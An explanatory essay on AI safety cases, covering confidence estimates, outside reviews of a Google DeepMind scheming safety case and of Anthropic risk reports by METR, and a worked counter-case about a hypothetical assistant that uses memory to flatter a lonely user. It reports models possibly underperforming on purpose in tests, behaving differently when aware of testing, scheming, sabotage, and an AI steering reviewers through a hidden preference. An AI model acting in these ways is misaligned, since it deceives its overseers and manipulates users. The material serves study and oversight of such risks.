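Barrett and colleagues tried these methods in 2025 on part of a safety case for cyberattacks. The case was meant to show that an AI system was not capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk. Since nobody can test a model on kinds of attack that do not exist yet, one part relied on the company's ability to take the system offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. The company would have to detect the attack within a day, revise its safety case within five more days, and shut the system down within one more.

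Including the side-claims, this small part of the case had seven elements. Barrett and colleagues gave them illustrative probabilities from 60% to 90%. Multiplying these gave about 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. Adding up the doubts instead gave zero confidence, because the doubts totalled more than 100%. Reaching 95% by either method would require about 99.3% confidence in each element.

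Finding believable numbers was harder than doing the arithmetic. One element depended on whether executives would switch off a profitable product, and no test can measure that in advance. The researchers had no human experts, so they asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, to play roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies estimated probabilities over up to five rounds and saw a summary of the group's answers after each one. On 100 past forecasting questions, their estimates were better calibrated than those of the forecasting site Metaculus, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened.

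The panel then judged eight defeaters from the cyber case. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being valid, and gave the eighth, that a model would scheme to get around its training, a 19% chance. Repeated runs produced similar answers, but that shows only that the method is consistent. Fifty copies of one model probably share many of its blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent experts would be.

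### Whether the numbers mean anything

Many safety engineers distrust numerical estimates of confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed such estimates negatively and one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone could reduce a body of evidence to a single number.

The best-known critics, Graydon and Holloway, examined 12 methods of calculating confidence and found that small changes to the inventors' own examples could produce absurd results. Bloomfield and Rushby describe one example in which a system's safety depended on engineers having listed all its hazards. When confidence in that list fell from 85% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Multiplying the confidence in each claim avoids this problem, but every uncertain claim that a careful author adds lowers the result, so a vague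 case with three claims can score higher than a thorough one with thirty.

Stating confidence in words can also mislead people. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which Bloomfield and Rushby say contributed to the failure. They also acknowledge that numbers can mislead, as when managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

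They defend numbers mainly as a way to compare arguments and find weak steps, and only after reviewers have accepted the logic. For the example assistant, suppose the developer is only 70% sure of claim 3, because return visits still count in favour of an update, but 95% sure of each of the other three sub-claims. Multiplying these gives 60%. Raising one of the stronger claims to 99% would bring the total to 63%, while raising claim 3 to 85% would bring it to 73%. The 60% itself is unreliable, but the comparison is a good reason to work on incentives before running another behaviour test.

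The critics are therefore right about the overall figure and the defenders about the comparison. The developer should publish the inputs, give a range instead of a single number, and show whether its conclusion changes when it varies the least certain inputs. It should also disclose any sub-claim it doubts, even when the average confidence is high.

### When the top claim is not supported

Barrett and colleagues explain that an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it attacks, and every claim above it, unsupported. The example assistant's record contains two unresolved defeaters, one about tests the assistant may recognise and one about pressure that builds up over many chats. The top claim must therefore be treated as unsupported for now, however high the calculated confidence. It should also be treated as unsupported if the residual doubts together exceed the limit set for them.

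The claim that the assistant manipulates users in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations may still be true, but the developer has not shown it. If live monitoring reliably put the rate at 3 in 10,000, the developer should record in the safety case that the claim is false, and would have to fix or withdraw the assistant.

A developer whose claim is merely unsupported can look for a narrower one that its evidence does support. Suppose it ran the limited early release with memory switched off, and people read 6,000 of the conversations and found no manipulation. Dividing 3 by 6,000 gives an upper limit of 5 in 10,000, provided that the readers missed nothing. If they would have missed one case in five, they would need to read 7,500. The claim might become:

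> At 95% confidence, fewer than 5 in 10,000 conversations over the next two months, with memory switched off, will contain manipulation that a reader could recognise from that conversation alone.

The evidence now comes from real use, so it does not depend on how the assistant behaves in tests. The shorter period leaves less time for the rate to drift upwards. The new wording also makes it explicit that the case does not cover pressure spread over many chats.

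The new claim would permit up to 5,000 manipulative conversations a day, and whoever approves the release may reasonably reject it. Narrowing a claim also does not protect anyone by itself. The developer would have to switch memory off for all users, or tell those who keep it on that the case does not cover them.

A developer can widen a narrow claim as evidence arrives. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar approach for aircraft, where engineers at first need confidence only in the first few planes over the first few months, and can then build on the operating record. If the example assistant's true rate of manipulation were 1 in 20,000 conversations, daily samples of 100,000 live conversations could probably support the original limit of 1 in 10,000 within a week. The claim would still apply only with memory off. To include memory again, the developer would have to release it to a small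 group first and find a better way to detect pressure that builds up across chats.

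## Reviewing the case from outside

The example assistant's developer chose the definition of manipulation, ran the tests and listed the doubts, and it also decides which of them it has answered. Its staff could do all of this honestly and still judge the product too leniently, because they want the case to succeed and every month without a release costs the company money. Outside reviewers don't share these pressures, but they need enough time, access and freedom to find what the staff missed.

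### Criticism of safety cases before AI

The Nimrod Review (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, describes a safety case that failed even with an outsider checking it. The review examined the 2006 accident in which a Nimrod aircraft caught fire and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case, which was the best chance to find a fire risk that had been in the design for decades. But the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe, and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the result without properly checking it.

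In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued that people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret ambiguous evidence as support. She thought they would learn more by trying to show that it is unsafe.

Defenders of safety cases reply that bad ones are no reason to abandon the method. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep it, but with shorter safety cases written by the operator's own staff. Feakins and colleagues use "paper safety" to describe the bureaucratic exercise that results from doing a safety case incorrectly. Assurance 2.0 also requires authors to search for defeaters. These replies only partly answer Leveson, because authors who favour supporting evidence may also favour the defeaters they can easily answer. Someone who gains nothing from approval should therefore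 search for defeaters too.

A similar dispute has begun in AI. Bowen and colleagues objected that safety cases let a developer stop testing once it has one compelling argument. Feakins and colleagues call this a questionable reading of British military practice, which requires reassessment until equipment leaves service. They suggest that AI researchers may have encouraged the mistake by concentrating on the moment of release.

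They also object to a proposal by Clymer and colleagues that reviewers consider a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Safety engineers designed risk cases to replace safety cases, and Britain's defence ministry rejected the idea. But its rejection of a replacement is weak evidence against using both.

### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. The company argued that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two.

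Six outsiders reviewed the case, each working about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe the steps:

1. The team studied safety cases and Assurance 2.0.
2. Each member read the case alone and wrote down any doubts.
3. They checked its scope, its purpose, the decision it was meant to support and its logic.
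4. They built their own model of the system.
5. They brainstormed ways the model could cause severe harm and worked out four in detail.
6. Some members weighed the evidence while others looked for counter-examples and read the sources that Google DeepMind had cited.
7. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against important parts of a safety case.

The team praised the case for being unusually explicit but found that it left out basic information. Although the review was about scheming, the same questions apply to manipulation:

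| What reviewers need | What they found | The same question for the example assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of the harm | No definition of "severe harm", so they chose their own: over $1 billion in losses, over 100 deaths or thousands of casualties | What counts as manipulation, and when is it serious? |
| A model of the system | No statement of whether the claim covered only the model or also its tools, memory and safeguards | Does the claim cover upgrade offers and remembered chats? |
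| The setting | "Internal deployment" could mean Google DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees | Which users, languages and tiers are included? |
| A period of validity | Four months for immediate successors, with no measurable sign that the case had lapsed | What change would end the case before six months? |
| The decision | No clear statement of whether Google used the case to approve a release | Who can refuse a release because of it? |

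Google DeepMind had argued that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm, on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause it. The reviewers also challenged that premise. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes, losing over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth. CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Google DeepMind could reply that these accidents did not involve scheming, but the top claim in its diagram covered any severe harm from a misaligned model.

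Reviewers of the example assistant could look for counter-examples to its developer's assumptions in the same way. If the developer assumes that manipulation leaves a recognisable cue in the text, the mattress advice with a hidden sponsor is a counter-example.

Two team members weighed the evidence formally, using the comparison of likelihoods that Assurance 2.0 recommends. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to narrow claims about how the model performed on those tests, but only weak support to claims about its abilities in real use. They gave no numerical scores in their main findings because their estimates were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They reported that the exercise made them examine the evidence more closely, but that its outputs were not directly useful.

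The first counter-case was that the tests could not show that the model lacked the dangerous abilities, partly because it might have underperformed on purpose. Another was an objection to comparing oversight of an AI system with oversight of employees, since an AI system can produce more work than people can check. The last was that testing the finished product is not enough without evidence about how the organisation builds and manages it. Incentive documents and alarm drills would supply some of that evidence for the example assistant.

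The review provides good evidence for the value of independent reading but weaker evidence for any particular method. Team members, especially the more experienced ones, had already noticed many of the problems after their first individual reading. One member, Robin Bloomfield, co-created Assurance 2.0, so the team's praise for it is not independent evidence that it works.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

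METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which are structured similarly to safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about the danger from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than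 the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They agreed with the report's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. Reviewers of the example assistant should likewise judge separately whether the top claim is probably true and whether the safety case shows it. They should also explain the first judgment, because a reason such as limited capabilities could stop applying when the developer changes the model.

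An earlier review shows why outside reviewers should ask for raw data. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and Anthropic's summary of it counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's sample size and wording. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

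Reviewers can also disagree with a developer about when a warning should have sounded. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. For the example assistant, reviewers should therefore check whether past monitoring data should have triggered the alarm, even if they accept the current rate of manipulation.

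In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out that companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. The example assistant's top claim is easier to check because it states a rate and a period. But experts barely agreed with Akbulut and colleagues' model judge about borderline conversations, so reviewers first need to find out whether they and the developer would label the same conversations as manipulative.

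### A procedure for the example assistant

The reviewers could work through seven steps:

1. **Restate the claim.** They write down what they think the developer is promising and ask it to confirm. For example, does a message count if it is manipulative only in light of last month's chats?
2. **List routes to harm independently.** Each reviewer does this alone, before reading the developer's list. A route that appears only on a reviewer's list may be a gap in the case.
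3. **Request documents and raw conversations.** They ask for the incentive documents, all test results, including abandoned tests, and the conversations behind the summaries.
4. **Relabel a blind sample.** They judge conversations without seeing the developer's labels.
5. **Run fresh tests.** They repeat the behaviour test with their own scenarios and their own model judge.
6. **Interview staff.** They speak to people separately, without managers present. They ask the owner of the alarm when it last stopped a release, and ask the people who write upgrade offers which wordings they rejected.
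7. **Write a counter-case.** They build the best argument they can that the top claim is false or that the evidence would look the same if it were.

The fourth step could overturn the developer's result. Suppose the assistant's monitoring covers 3 million conversations in a month. The developer's readers confirm 144 flagged conversations as manipulative and reject another 3,000. If the judge catches 80% of manipulative conversations, the rate is 0.6 per 10,000.

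The reviewers mix the 144 confirmed conversations with 600 randomly chosen rejected ones. They agree with the developer about all 144 but think that 30 of the 600 were manipulative. If the same share of all rejected conversations were manipulative, there would be 150 more cases, and the estimated rate would rise to about 1.2 per 10,000, above the limit. The reviewers and the developer would then have to compare their reasons for the 30 disputed labels before either could rely on the rate.

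The Google DeepMind review took three months, and the example assistant's case expires after six months at most. If the reviewers start only when the case is finished, half of that time may pass before they report. They should complete the first two steps while the developer is still testing, and return the case immediately if the claim is too vague to check. Barrett's team said that with closer contact with Google DeepMind, it could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information.

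### A counter-case against the example assistant

The reviewers might make this counter-claim:

> The assistant uses its memory to flatter lonely users for weeks. This affects more than 1 in 10,000 conversations, and the developer's checks would not detect it.

They could illustrate it with Martin, who has just moved to a town where he knows nobody. He tells the assistant that he is lonely and shows it some ordinary photographs. It calls them original, and he returns the next evening. Its memory now records that he is alone and likes praise for his photographs. After six weeks of compliments from the assistant, he hears from a member of a local photography club that his work needs improvement, and he stops going to the club. He then asks the assistant how to resign from his job to become a photographer. It gives him an accurate list of steps and wishes him luck.

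A reader could pass each of these conversations. Under the developer's published rulings, flattery counts as manipulation when a user relies on it for a decision, and for most of this time Martin had no decision to make. When he did, the assistant said nothing about his photographs. The top claim requires readers to consider each conversation together with earlier ones, but the daily checks don't include the earlier ones.

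The counter-case also needs a reason to think this happens often enough to matter. The developer still counts return visits in favour of an update, so it is more likely to keep one that makes the assistant bring lonely people back with praise. In Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, about 1 in 1,200 showed severe attachment to the assistant. At that rate, the example assistant would have about 8,300 such conversations a day. If repeated flattery over many chats made one in eight of them manipulative, those alone would exceed the limit.

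Each kind of evidence could miss it:

| Evidence | Why it might miss Martin |
|---|---|
| Experiments | Most last one session, and a balanced assistant built from the same model may flatter people too |
| Behaviour tests | The judge labels each conversation separately, even when a simulated user returns for weeks |
| Probe for deception | The assistant may praise the photographs without ever having judged them mediocre |
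| Live monitoring | With 1% sampling, the developer would probably see none or one of his 45 conversations |
| Complaints and surveys | Martin is pleased with the assistant |

The developer could test the argument with 200 sets of mediocre photographs. The assistant would assess each set twice, once with an empty memory and once with a memory of six weeks of a lonely user's chats. Raters who did not know which memory the assistant had would score how much it praised the photographs. If the average score rose from 5 out of 10 to 7 with the chats in memory, the chats would be making the assistant more flattering. If it stayed at 5, the counter-case would be much weaker, although the developer should also have photographers rate the pictures in case the assistant flatters everyone equally.

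The counter-case does not prove that the assistant treats people this way. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial of an agreeable AI makes part of it plausible, but the effect on people's social satisfaction was small. But the burden of proof is on the developer, so the original top claim should be treated as unsupported until the developer answers the counter-case. The counter-case would not undermine the narrower claim from the previous section, because that claim covers only single conversations with memory off.

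### Access and confidentiality

Access has varied widely across published reviews. The Google DeepMind team worked almost entirely from public documents. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff. For a later review of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's main disagreement, according to its summary of that review (2026), was that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment.

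In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish some information because criminals or competitors could use it, so it wants evaluators to examine that information and publish their conclusions.

But reviewers with more access may be able to publish less of what persuaded them. The October review drew only on Anthropic's report, and Anthropic, which had the right to veto or redact the review, removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which important kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers could therefore see where they had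 to trust METR, but they could not check its reasoning.

The example assistant's reviewers should have at least the same right to disclose redactions, and the developer should have no veto over their verdict. Users' privacy is a separate reason for secrecy. To protect it, reviewers could read the conversations on the developer's computers, with names removed, and publish counts and invented examples that resemble the real ones. The developer should tell users that outsiders may read their conversations. It shouldn't use privacy to justify withholding advertising rules or failed experiments, which contain no personal information.

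### Pay and independence

A reviewer who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on the developer. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. For the example assistant, the developer could pay a fixed fee into a fund run by a regulator or another independent body. That body would choose the reviewers and pay them regardless of what they conclude. Reviewers should serve a fixed term that the developer cannot end because it dislikes a finding.

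Personal ties can also affect judgement. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too closely connected to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

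METR has been willing to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which is some reason to trust METR despite these ties. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because even an honest reviewer cannot protect users if the company can ignore the findings or end the arrangement. The example assistant's developer could agree in advance not to release an update while a serious finding is unresolved, and give a regulator the power to enforce that agreement.

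### When the case persuades by presentation

A safety case can itself persuade people for reasons that have little to do with its evidence. A 300-page document with hundreds of claims might impress an executive by its volume, much as the AI persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments swayed participants by the volume of their claims. To limit this effect, reviewers should see the test results and form a rough view before they read the developer's argument.

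AI tools make the problem worse because they can produce a tidy argument quickly. Barrett and colleagues warn that such documents may appear coherent even if no one understands them. An AI system could also steer the people reviewing a case, much as the experts in Anthropic's trial followed an agent's hidden preference without mentioning it.

Anthropic's August report includes a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A model may well find mistakes in an assessment of itself, and people can check any mistake it reports. Its approval is much less useful, because it may share the authors' blind spots or favour a conclusion that lets the company release the model. Reviewers could test an AI tool by giving it two versions of the example assistant's case, with the same evidence but opposite conclusions. If it approved both, they could learn nothing about the evidence from its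 approval.

The person who makes the final decision needs testing too. Barrett and colleagues propose checking whether decision-makers can explain a safety case, reason from it, predict what would follow from a change, challenge it and revise their views. They have written questions to test these abilities but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers. Reviewers could ask the manager responsible for the example assistant what would happen if its model judge caught 60% of manipulative conversations instead of 80%. If the true rate stayed at the limit, the average number of confirmed cases would fall from 8 a day to 6. A manager who would mistake that fall for an improvement is not ready to approve the release.
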